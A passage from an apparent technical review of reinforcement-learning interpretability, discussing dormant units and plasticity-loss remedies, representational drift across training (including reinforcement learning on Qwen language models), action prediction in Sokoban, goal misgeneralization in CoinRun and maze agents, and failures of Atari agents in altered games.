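The last result is hard to interpret because a smaller learning rate alone can slow learning. Earlier agents also reached expert scores in Pong with only three to eight live units, though training took much longer. Most of the comparisons use a single run per setting. Norton found that a trained encoder lowers its offset early in training, so the background may kill fewer units in an ordinary agent.

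Sokar and Castro (2025) studied agents with trained encoders and networks four times the usual width. According to Norton, they found many of the dormant units in the dense layer that receives the flattened convolutional output. Fewer units were dormant when they replaced flattening with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. In the maze network, this would reduce the dense layer's inputs from 8,192 to 128 and its weights from about 2.1 million to about 33,000. Sokar and Castro did not test why pooling helps. It reduces the number of inputs per unit, but it also removes information about position.

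Trumpp and colleagues compared two ways of joining convolutional layers to dense layers, flattening and pooling, at several image resolutions. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the dormant share of the flattening network rose with resolution, even though larger images gave it more weights. On the harder set, the share fell slightly. The pooling network had fewer dormant units on both sets, especially the harder one. These results fit the idea that a demanding task makes an agent use more of its network, but they also show that the way the layers are joined affects the share of dormant units.

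Layer normalization also helps keep units alive. For each input, it shifts and rescales a layer's totals to have a standard average and spread, so they are unlikely to stay negative for every unit. In Norton's image classifiers, normalizing the totals just before the ReLU kept 250 of 256 units alive in one setting, compared with 7 without it. Normalizing the encoder's outputs helped in only one of two settings, so it matters where the normalization is applied.

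### Why growing weights slow learning

Normalization can worsen another problem, the slowing of learning as weights grow. Because normalization rescales a layer's totals, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change its output, but it halves the gradient. In plain gradient descent, each step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Weights tend to grow during training, so learning can eventually stall. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes this as a decay of the effective learning rate. Researchers counter it by steadily shrinking the weights, which is called weight decay, or by rescaling them to a fixed overall size.

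Kastner and colleagues argue that a layer's weights can also become too uneven. As the gradient passes backwards through a layer during training, the weight matrix multiplies each component of the gradient by one of the matrix's singular values. If two of these values are 3 and 0.01, the matrix scales one component 300 times as much as the other. This does little harm if new tasks require changes along the strong directions, but if they require changes along the weak ones, the earlier layers receive almost no gradient.

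To test this, the team trained networks on handwritten digits, varying how uneven the starting weights were while keeping their overall size the same. Networks with more uneven starting weights took longer to fit the training images. The theory gives a lower bound on this slowdown that grows only with the logarithm of the unevenness. Raising the unevenness ratio from 100 to 10,000 would roughly double the bound, so the bound alone doesn't imply a dramatic loss of plasticity.

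Their remedy, SingularClip, periodically moves every singular value into a fixed range. For reinforcement learning they use a range from 1/4 to 4, so no singular value can be more than 16 times another right after the correction. The lower limit is needed because the smallest values could otherwise shrink towards zero. They report strong performance in both classification and reinforcement learning.

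Networks with large weights can still learn with some training methods. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* also trained networks with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the networks that score best. On simple control tasks, these networks' weights became 10 to 100 times larger without loss of plasticity. Weights this large push nearly all action probabilities to 0 or 1, which leaves PPO almost no gradient, but random changes to the weights can still alter the agent's behaviour.

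### Resetting units or whole networks

Sokar and colleagues restore dormant units with a method called ReDo, which regularly checks every layer, gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. At a threshold of 0, the reset doesn't change the network's output on the sampled inputs, because the dormant units contributed nothing to it. They usually used a threshold of 0.1, which changes the output slightly but worked better.

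In tests on 17 Atari games with four times as many updates per step as usual, DQN with ReDo scored higher than DQN with weight decay or periodic resets of the second-to-last layer. Making the network two or four times wider helped only a little, and the share of dormant units stayed about the same. Resetting random units or the most active ones made performance collapse, so the benefit doesn't come from adding noise to the network. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so they are weaker evidence about very long training.

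A full reset is more drastic because it discards everything the network has learned, so the agent plays badly until it has retrained. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this drop by using two networks, one of which plays while the other learns from the same stored experience. At fixed intervals, they reset the playing network and the other takes over, so a network never plays straight after a reset. In simulated body-control tasks, the area under the learning curve was about 38% higher than for the same algorithm without resets, and 12% higher than with ordinary full resets. Shrinking both networks so that together they were the size of one made little difference, so the gain doesn't come from extra capacity.

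These results show that older networks can limit an agent's performance, but not which change in the network is responsible, because a full reset removes dormant units, large weights and low rank at once.

### Keeping the features evenly spread

Saheb Pasand and colleagues try to keep the features in a shape that makes moving targets easier to follow. Suppose the value estimate is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$, and let $w^*$ be the best weights for the current targets. If $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary in each direction and stays constant, the error $e = w - w^*$ changes at the rate

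$$\dot e = -2\Sigma e - \Sigma^{-1}\dot b$$

where $\dot b$ depends on how fast the targets move. The first term reduces the error, but only slowly in directions where the features hardly vary. With variances of 1 and 1 in two directions and fixed targets, 13.5% of the error would remain in each direction after one unit of time. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, 2.2% would remain in one direction and 82% in the other. The second term also amplifies the effect of moving targets in directions with little variance.

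The team therefore added a penalty that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. To compute it, they project the features onto random directions and compare each projection with a bell curve. They tested this on all 57 Atari games with PQN, a form of Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel. The area under the learning curve increased in 51 games, with a median gain of 138%. The mean gain was 889%, so some games must have improved far more than the median, perhaps because the original agent scored close to zero in them. In the games for which the paper plots internal measures, rank stayed higher and fewer units became dormant.

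PPO also improved, but by less. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest this is because PPO trains on fresher data and changes its targets less abruptly. A penalty that made the variances equal but didn't require a bell curve helped PQN less, so higher rank alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Removing and adding units

Some methods change the network's architecture during training. Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant units has little immediate effect on an agent, and they cite earlier work in which up to 90% of an agent's weights could be removed with little loss of performance. But removing units doesn't restore a network's ability to learn, so other methods add new ones.

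Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, developed such a method for teams of cooperating agents. They trained the agents on five simple tasks in turn and then returned them to the first. The error levelled off well above where it had been the first time, even with ample training. Their method, KNIFE, replaces a unit that has nearly stopped learning with three units:

- a frozen copy of the original unit, which preserves what it does;
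- a new unit with random weights, which can learn;
- a frozen unit with the new unit's incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weights.

The new unit and its frozen opposite cancel out at first, so the layer's output doesn't change. As the new unit learns, it stops cancelling its frozen opposite and starts to affect the output. KNIFE then gradually shrinks the frozen units and removes them when their weights are close to zero. Liu and colleagues report that KNIFE did better than ReDo and several other methods in combat games and simpler tasks.

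### When the measures disagree

A network can have a high rank and many dormant units at the same time, because a weakly active unit can count as dormant and still add to the rank. Suppose four units have mean activations of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and each responds at a constant strength to a different quarter of the inputs. The last two have scores of 0.5, so half the layer is dormant at a threshold of 0.5. But the singular values are in the ratio 3:3:1:1, so the rank is 4, the highest possible. Neither measure shows whether the units respond to anything useful.

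Units that count as dormant may still be learning. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to provide emergency phone coverage, using a shared PPO policy with small dense layers. In the policy network's first layer, about 45% of units were dormant at a threshold of 0.5, but only about 17% had negligible gradients. At least 62% of the dormant units therefore had non-negligible gradients, and resetting them with ReDo could have erased what they had learned. A ReLU that outputs zero for every input can't receive a gradient, so these units must have responded weakly or rarely. When Qiu and colleagues reset only dormant units that also had little gradient, the dormant share fell from 40–45% to 10–20% and the typical return rose by 24.9%.

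Liu and colleagues propose a measure that ignores activations. They divide the size of a unit's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, average the result over time, and divide that by the layer's average. A unit is "stagnant" if it scores below 0.25. For example, if a layer has two units with the same gradient of 0.1, but one has weights of size 1 and the other of size 20, their scores are about 1.9 and 0.1. The second is stagnant even if it is highly active. When they created more stagnant units by altering the gradients without changing the network's output, the agents learned a simple game less accurately. This is weak evidence for the measure, because interfering with the gradients would probably impair learning anyway.

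The counts also depend on the type of unit and the data. In the neuroevolution study, networks for a simulated running robot had almost no dormant units, but they used tanh units, which can get stuck near 1 or −1 and stop learning while their activations remain large. In another task, driving a car up a hill, many units were dormant from the start because random actions produced nearly identical observations. Like Norton's results for Pong, this shows that a high dormant count doesn't necessarily mean training damaged the network.

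Weight size isn't an independent check either. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that dormant units receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their weights unopposed. A network with many dormant units can therefore have smaller weights overall, even though dormant units and large weights are both supposed to be signs of lost plasticity.

Deliberately raising one of these measures has had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values, which usually raised the rank. When agents learned from recorded play, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it improved Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN, by 20.6%, but lowered DQN's median performance by 11.5%. The team concluded that the penalty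 treats a symptom. Maheshwari and colleagues say that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown, and cite work showing that each proposed sign of it can fail or reverse in some settings.

### Whether these changes make networks easier to interpret

Most of these studies measure scores and learning speed, so they don't show whether a network with fewer dormant units or a higher rank is easier to interpret. Kumar and colleagues' grid-world test comes fairly close to testing this for rank, because it fits the optimal values with a linear function of the features, which is a kind of linear probe. The fit got worse as the rank collapsed, which suggests that collapse can remove information researchers might want to read. However, the test covers only optimal values, not other information such as objects or positions.

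Norton checked whether the units counted as live were the ones the agent used. If so, setting those units to zero should ruin the agent's play, while doing the same to the supposedly dead ones should make little difference. This held in the first Breakout experiments and only just held in Space Invaders, but it failed in three other experiments. Someone trying to understand an agent therefore can't safely ignore every unit below a threshold.

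Trumpp and colleagues compared dormant units and saliency maps in their flattening and pooling networks. Saliency maps don't show whether individual channels have a clear meaning or whether editing them has the expected effect. Pooling could make some information harder to find, because earlier layers have to encode any positions the agent needs.

Spreading features evenly might help linear probes by preserving more directions, but it could also make single units harder to name. Saheb Pasand and colleagues' penalty favours no particular set of directions, so it does not encourage the network to represent one object in one unit. A direct test would be to train the same agent with and without one of these remedies, then compare how well probes work on each network and how precisely an edit, such as removing the buzzsaw pattern in CoinRun, changes behaviour.

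## Whether an interpretation survives further training or a new run

Removing the buzzsaw pattern from the CoinRun network, or editing channel 55 of the maze network to signal cheese where there is none, relies on how one set of weights represents these objects. If training continues, or someone trains the same architecture again from new random weights, the network may represent the same object in a different place. The old probe, label or steering vector may then fail even though the network still represents buzzsaws or cheese well.

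### Keeping a probe fixed or fitting it again

A researcher can keep a linear probe's weights and score it on a later checkpoint's activations, which shows whether the old probe still works. Fitting a new probe to those activations shows whether the information is still there in a linear form. The curves for AlphaZero and the Sokoban planning agent came from new probes fitted at every checkpoint, so an encoding could have moved within the activations many times without changing the curves.

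Suppose two units encode the position of the cheese. Unit 1 outputs $h$, which is −1 when the cheese is on the left and +1 when it is on the right. Unit 2 outputs $v$, which is −1 when the cheese is at the bottom and +1 when it is at the top. All four combinations are equally common. A probe for the horizontal position copies unit 1. Further training then rotates the encoding by a quarter turn, so that unit 1 outputs $-v$ and unit 2 outputs $h$. If the next layer's weights rotate to match, the agent behaves exactly as before. But the old probe outputs the vertical position with its sign flipped, so its $R^2$ falls from 1 to −1, while a new probe that copies unit 2 has an $R^2$ of 1.

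Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of activations without fitting a probe at all. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the activations of two networks for the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

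where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if the activations rotate or all grow by the same factor. For the quarter turn it is exactly 1.

CKA doesn't replace the probes, as two other changes to the same pair of units show:

| Change | Old probe, $R^2$ | New probe, $R^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding makes a quarter turn | −1 | 1 | 1 |
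| Unit 1 doubles its output | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Unit 1, only a tenth as strong as unit 2 to begin with, falls silent | 0 | 0 | Above 0.999 |

In the last row the network has lost the horizontal position completely, but CKA barely changes because the direction that encoded it was weak. The old probe gives the same score in the last two rows, and only the new probe distinguishes a harmless change of scale from a real loss.

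Labels on single units are even less likely to carry over to a separate training run. Swapping channel 55 with another channel throughout the maze network, along with all the weights attached to them, would leave the policy unchanged. Training doesn't favor any particular channel for a given function, so there is no reason to expect a second run to represent the cheese in channel 55. A researcher has to search the new network and can at best hope that the same method works.

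### Stored memories that go out of date

Recurrent agents run into this problem during their own training. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied it in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced R2D2, a form of DQN with a memory. Many copies of the agent play at once and store stretches of their play, which a separate process uses to train the network.

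To train on a stretch from the middle of an episode, the network needs a memory state to start from. The state the agent had at that moment can be stored and reused, but the weights will have changed by the time the stretch is used for training, so the current network starts from a state that an older version produced. Kapturowski and colleagues called the change in the network "representational drift" and the outdated memory "recurrent state staleness." A fixed probe has the reverse mismatch, because it was fitted to old activations and is applied to new ones.

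Staleness was measured by how far a different memory state shifts the action values that the same network computes for the same frame. This is sensible because a memory can change a great deal in directions that don't affect any action.

Their remedy, which they called burn-in, was to run the current network over the first few steps of the stretch without training on them. This updates the memory using the current weights before training begins on the remaining steps. How much it helps depends on how quickly an error in the starting state fades. If each step preserved 90% of the error, 1.5% would remain after 40 steps, but if each step preserved 99%, 67% would remain. Burn-in also can't re-encode something the agent saw before the stretch began, because those earlier steps aren't replayed.

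R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, but that gain came from the whole design, so it doesn't show how much staleness had lowered earlier agents' scores.

The same caution applies to moving a memory from one network to another. The blind navigation agents' memories helped a second agent only after Wijmans and colleagues had trained it to use them.

### Freezing the features and changing the goal

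In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a representation remains useful when the task changes. They trained DQN agents in a 15 by 15 maze to reach a goal that the image did not show. They then froze the layers that produce the features, gave each agent a new value network with random weights, and trained only that network to reach a different goal. For comparison, they trained an entire network from scratch on the new goal.

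The study covered 173 goals and 30 kinds of agent, with five runs of each kind, for 25,950 combinations. The kinds differed in their auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that the network learns alongside the main task, such as the agent's coordinates or the next set of features. They also differed in the units of the feature layer. Some used ordinary ReLUs, and others used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which spreads each number over 20 units, only a few of which respond at a time.

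Many of the ReLU representations did better than learning from scratch when the new goal was close to the old one, judged by how the agent can move around the walls. For distant goals, many did much worse than learning from scratch. Almost all the FTA representations did better than learning from scratch, and the distance between the goals made little difference. The frozen ReLU features had apparently become specialized to one part of the maze, even though the walls and the rules of movement were the same for every goal.

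None of the frozen representations beat learning from scratch when the new value network was linear. All the successful transfers used a value network with two hidden layers. The features may therefore contain the information needed for a new goal in a form that a linear probe would not detect.

Wang and colleagues also measured six general properties of each representation. In the representations that transferred best, the value function was a much simpler function of the features than of the raw image. These representations were also moderately sparse, meaning that a moderate share of the features was active at once, and moderately orthogonal, meaning that different states had fairly distinct patterns of features. An elaborate DQN variant that transferred between modes of three Atari games also simplified the value function a lot, but its features were more sparse and more orthogonal than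 those in the maze. These properties are useful for comparing networks that have no units in common, but they can't show whether a particular label or direction carries over, because two networks can be equally sparse and encode completely different things.

Extra training objectives can change what a newly fitted probe finds. In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, Wang (2020) fitted linear probes for the agent's position in a similar maze. Most auxiliary tasks made the position easier to read, but training the network to reconstruct its input made it harder, although a separate decoder could redraw the image, including the agent. In a second game, where the agent collects coloured fruit, training the network to predict its next features made the agent's position easier to read, but the fruit's colour was harder to read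 than with other auxiliary tasks. A probe result from one agent may therefore not hold for another agent with the same environment and main reward. The ForageWorld agents were an extreme case, since probes for position fell to chance without the extra position objective.

### Different seeds and different algorithms

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) lets researchers compare algorithms while holding the architecture nearly constant. It contains agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three runs from different random weights for each. The algorithms include value-based methods such as DQN, methods that adjust the policy directly, and evolutionary methods such as a genetic algorithm. All the agents use the three convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN. For the five algorithms that the team trained themselves, they also released checkpoints, some chosen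 by training time and some by score. Researchers can therefore compare agents of similar skill, which matters because a difference between a good agent and a bad one may have nothing to do with the algorithm.

The team looked mainly at the filters in the first layer, which are the easiest to interpret because they act directly on the image. Networks trained by gradient descent sometimes had filters that detect edges, though these were less crisp than the ones in image classifiers. The filters in evolved networks were less regular. Each agent received the last four frames as input. The gradient-trained networks gave more weight to the newest frame, while the evolved networks did not clearly give any frame more weight than the others.

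These differences don't always correspond to differences in behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a classifier trained to tell which algorithm had produced a given frame often confused A2C, a gradient-based relative of PPO, with the two evolutionary methods, because all three tended to settle on the same mediocre strategy. Agents trained in very different ways can play alike, so a researcher can't assume that a description of one network's filters applies to another because the two agents play the same way. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the team compared filters across many games and didn't focus on Seaquest.

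Such and colleagues also plotted the frames visited by several agents on one t-SNE map. The agents can share a map because the team built it from the console's memory, which has the same format for every agent, rather than from activations. The map therefore compares the situations that agents get into but doesn't show how their networks encode them.

The comparisons between AlphaZero's two probed runs and between the 13 maze networks cover timing and behaviour, so they also don't show whether the internal encodings match.

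### A fixed dictionary for a language model

The most direct measurements of drift come from two 2026 studies of language models, which are transformers trained first to predict text and then often by reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model received a reward when it answered a mathematics problem correctly and in a required format. The training method, GRPO, is similar to PPO but compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic.

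The team saved 13 checkpoints over 600 training steps, including the starting model. At each checkpoint, they recorded activations in a late layer at the last token (roughly, a piece of a word) of each question. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. This one had 12,288 features and used 32 at a time. The team trained one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints and kept it fixed, because separate dictionaries would have numbered their features in an arbitrary order.

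Let $A$ be the set of active features in the starting model and $B$ the set in a later checkpoint. Their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the feature sets fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. If each set contains 32 features, they share about 27. Most of the description therefore survived, although a label on one of the other features might not have.

The dictionary had already learned from the later checkpoints, so it could include directions that only became important after training began. A dictionary fitted only to the starting model, which this figure doesn't test, might have done worse. The dictionary also left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The small increase suggests that it fitted all the checkpoints about equally well, but changes in that unexplained variation wouldn't show up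 in the overlap.

Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and gradual. The evidence that it is gradual is mixed, because about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, before the second checkpoint. Its size is also unclear, because they report two different figures and don't explain the difference. In one analysis, the maximum change in a feature's average activation in the late layer is 0.060, but in a comparison of training methods, single features change by up to 0.81.

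The features that grew stronger during training mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Adding their directions to the starting model raised the share of correct and properly formatted answers from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Random directions didn't have this effect. The feature directions therefore seem to do much the same thing before and after training.

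Removing a second group of features, associated with arithmetic, from the trained model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, even when answers were graded regardless of format. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the starting model. An edit can therefore have a large effect at one checkpoint and a small one at another, even with the same dictionary.

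The team's account of what reinforcement learning does also depended on how long they trained. In the shorter run, the improvement was mostly in formatting. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and most of this gain came after the first 600 steps.

Du and colleagues also compared how different training methods changed the features. Across four methods, the changes had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so their general direction was similar but far from identical. GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in the features they weakened (0.61) than in those they strengthened (0.28). The strengthened directions also depended on the kind of sparse autoencoder used to find them. Directions from different kinds trained on the same activations matched better than chance, but with an average best cosine of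 only about 0.30.

### Directions fitted again after training

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. In each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi found a direction that separates the two groups by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other, and used a linear probe to get a second estimate. Nabi then repeated both steps on a public version of the model that someone else had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, rather than reusing the original directions.

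The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.453 for the first method and 0.445 for the second, an angle of about 63 degrees. The lowest values, around 0.17, were in the middle layers. New probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly after training, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The activations for the same question also changed, by a cosine distance of 0.013 in the first layer and 0.511 in the last.

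An average cosine of 0.45 is far above chance, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. A more useful baseline is the cosine between the two estimates within the original model, which averaged 0.85, so the change after training is larger than the disagreement between methods. But the two estimates also agreed least in the middle layers. Some of the apparent rotation there may occur because the choice of direction is partly arbitrary when many directions separate two groups almost perfectly.

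Nabi did not test how well the old direction classifies questions on the new model, which is what a researcher with an old probe would most want to know. The cosine of 0.45 is not enough to work this out, because accuracy also depends on how spread out each group is. Suppose the averages of the two groups in the new model are 10 units apart, which puts them 4.5 units apart along the old direction. If each group is normally distributed along that direction with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold reset to halfway between the averages misclassifies about 1% of questions. With a standard deviation of 3, it misclassifies about 23%.

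The direction could also reflect mathematical vocabulary rather than reasoning, because a classifier that used only the words in the questions scored 0.991 on the same measure. Question length alone scored only 0.66 after Nabi had matched the two groups for length, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.48. These controls rule out some simple errors, but not the vocabulary explanation. Nabi also couldn't determine when the direction moved or which part of the training moved it, because the study used a single trained checkpoint from an outside source.

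The two studies may reach different conclusions about how much reinforcement learning changes a model because they measured different things in different models after different amounts of training. Both found larger changes in later layers. If this holds more widely, a probe on an early layer should stay accurate for longer during further training than one near the output.

### Why agents that learn from pixels may drift differently

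The convolutional agents started from random weights, so early in training their representations probably change far more than those of the two language models, which had learned useful representations before reinforcement learning began. Late in training the two cases are more alike, but an agent's improving play still changes the images it sees, whereas Du and colleagues and Nabi measured activations on questions that did not depend on the model's behaviour. GRPO also has no critic, so training did not adjust the language models' features to fit changing value estimates.

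A convolutional network's architecture could help some interpretations survive further training. ReLU and pooling act on each channel separately, so the network can't rotate its channels freely and still compute the same thing. If a channel in a maze network already tracks the cheese well, further training may leave it in place and only adjust its strength. A label such as "channel 55 tracks the cheese" would then stay accurate for longer within a single run than an interpretation based on a direction spread over a thousand dimensions. One could test this by fitting a probe and an edit to a maze network halfway through training, then applying both unchanged to every later checkpoint.

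An interpretation is worth retesting after further training even when the agent's behaviour is steady. In the mouse that learned in stages, the LLC kept falling after the policy had settled, which suggests that a network can keep changing how it computes its policy after its choices have stopped changing.

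## How well the representation predicts behaviour

An agent's next moves are easier to predict in levels like those it trained on than in a changed environment. Predicting how its choices will shift with more training is a separate problem. Each kind of prediction needs its own baseline. In familiar levels, the baseline is a predictor that is given the observation but no activations. In a changed environment, it is what an observer could guess from the agent's past behaviour. For further training, it is the assumption that the agent's choices will stay the same.

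### The next five moves in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each and tried to predict each agent's next five moves. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned simulator. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use the simulator. The other two are model-free. One is a DRC, the type of recurrent convolutional network in which Bush and colleagues later found plans. The other is a memoryless IMPALA agent, which Chung and colleagues class as non-planning.

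A separate network, the predictor, was trained on up to 50,000 moves and tested on 10,000 more. Each prediction covered five moves and counted as correct only if all five were right. The agents always took their most probable action. In the baseline, the predictor received only the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. In the other tests, it also received information from inside the agent. For MuZero this was the line of play that its search had visited most, and for Thinker it was all the simulated lines. For the model-free agents, it was activations from the DRC's memory and from the IMPALA agent's last convolutional layer.

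For MuZero, the plan raised accuracy in predicting all five moves from 40% to 87%. If errors on the moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker showed a similar gain. The plan is already a list of moves the agent tends to follow, although MuZero searches again at every step and can produce a different plan.

Activations only moderately improved predictions of the DRC and IMPALA agents' behaviour. They may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from, so the gain doesn't show that they contain a plan. This probably explains at least some of the gain, since the IMPALA agent showed it too.

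In a second test, the team painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Activations from the model-free agents didn't improve the predictions. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect the reward. Consistent with this, adding earlier layers of the IMPALA network helped slightly, presumably because those layers still encoded the square. But the explanation seems incomplete, since the predictor also received the board, including the blue square, as input. If the activations had revealed the agent's route in a usable form, the predictor could have checked whether the route crossed the square. This may have been difficult, though, because the predictor compressed the board to 128 numbers before combining it with the activations.

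For the model-free agents, running the policy in a simulator predicted behaviour better than reading the activations did. The team trained a simulator alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. Predictions made this way, of both the moves and the visits to the blue square, were more accurate than those made from the explicit planners' own plans. This is a demanding baseline for interpretability because it requires no understanding of the network.

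The simulators were very accurate, so the team repeated the tests under three conditions that reduced their accuracy. They used a much smaller simulator, which sometimes let a box pass through a wall. They replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, which a deterministic simulator can't predict. They also displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. Predictions of the agent's moves generally lost more accuracy when they were based on simulated play than when they were based on internal plans. A search can still produce a sensible plan if the simulator gets values and rewards roughly right, but an agent running inside a poor simulator receives images unlike any it trained on and may behave differently. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

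### When the coin or the cheese moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided hazards competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

The formal definition of goal-directedness uses only behaviour. It compares how likely the observed path would be from an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it would be from a fixed policy chosen without reference to a goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of 6.7%.

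The agent might have missed the coin because its network didn't represent it, or because the policy ignored that information. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The coin therefore had little effect on the critic's output, though earlier layers could still have represented it. The 2020 CoinRun network had a pattern that detected coins, even though the coin was also always at the end of the level.

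The coin had some influence on the actor, which missed it somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent outperformed expectations by 3.63%, but suggests that this could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The actor's behaviour also did not match the critic's values at the end of the level. When the team made the final wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases, so the critic's values did not predict where the agent would stop in any of them.

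Other tests separated features that had always occurred together. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Another agent was rewarded for each chest it opened with a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display. The agent had plausibly learned to collect keys for their own sake, which had worked well while they were scarce. It is unlikely to have confused keys with chests, since it had learned to use both.

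Editing the maze network's activations showed more directly that the network could represent cheese outside the training region, and that the policy used this information in some mazes but not in others.

More varied training reduces the problem, but how much variation an agent needs depends on the task. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agents' choices. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, agents still relied on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward information on those levels.

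### Simpler Atari games that break trained agents

If an agent fails in a changed game, the new game may just be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for changes that make Atari games easier or leave their difficulty about the same. They made these changes by overwriting values in the console's memory, then tested agents that had trained only on the original games. Typical scores before and after were:

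| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

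In the Pong test, known as "lazy enemy", the computer opponent stops moving, and most of the agents lose badly because they relied on its paddle to locate the ball. The opponent normally moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *HackAtari* (2024) had already described Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

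An observer would not have expected this failure from the saliency maps, which highlight the ball and both paddles and so suggest that the agent tracks everything relevant. The ball is still on the screen in the altered game, and even untrained filters would preserve much of the information about its position. The policy therefore probably failed to use information that its early layers still had. This could be checked by fitting a probe for the ball's height in normal play and testing it with the lazy enemy. If the probe failed too, the later layers must have been encoding the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

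IMPALA's better result in Pong is hard to explain. Blüml and colleagues emphasize its larger network and suggest that its training method may also help. But they describe their PPO network as the small standard one in one place and as an IMPALA-style network in another. If the second description is right, the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

The Kangaroo failure may come more from the agent's goal than from missing information. The player earns points for punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Agents that mainly learned to punch enemies have little to do when the enemies are gone, even if they can see the route to the baby.

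Some of the tested agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Changing colours hardly affected them, but most changes to the rules or movement still caused large drops in score. Agents built from decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of 15 games. Since these agents all received the positions as input, the remaining drops came from learned rules that stopped working, not from poor perception.

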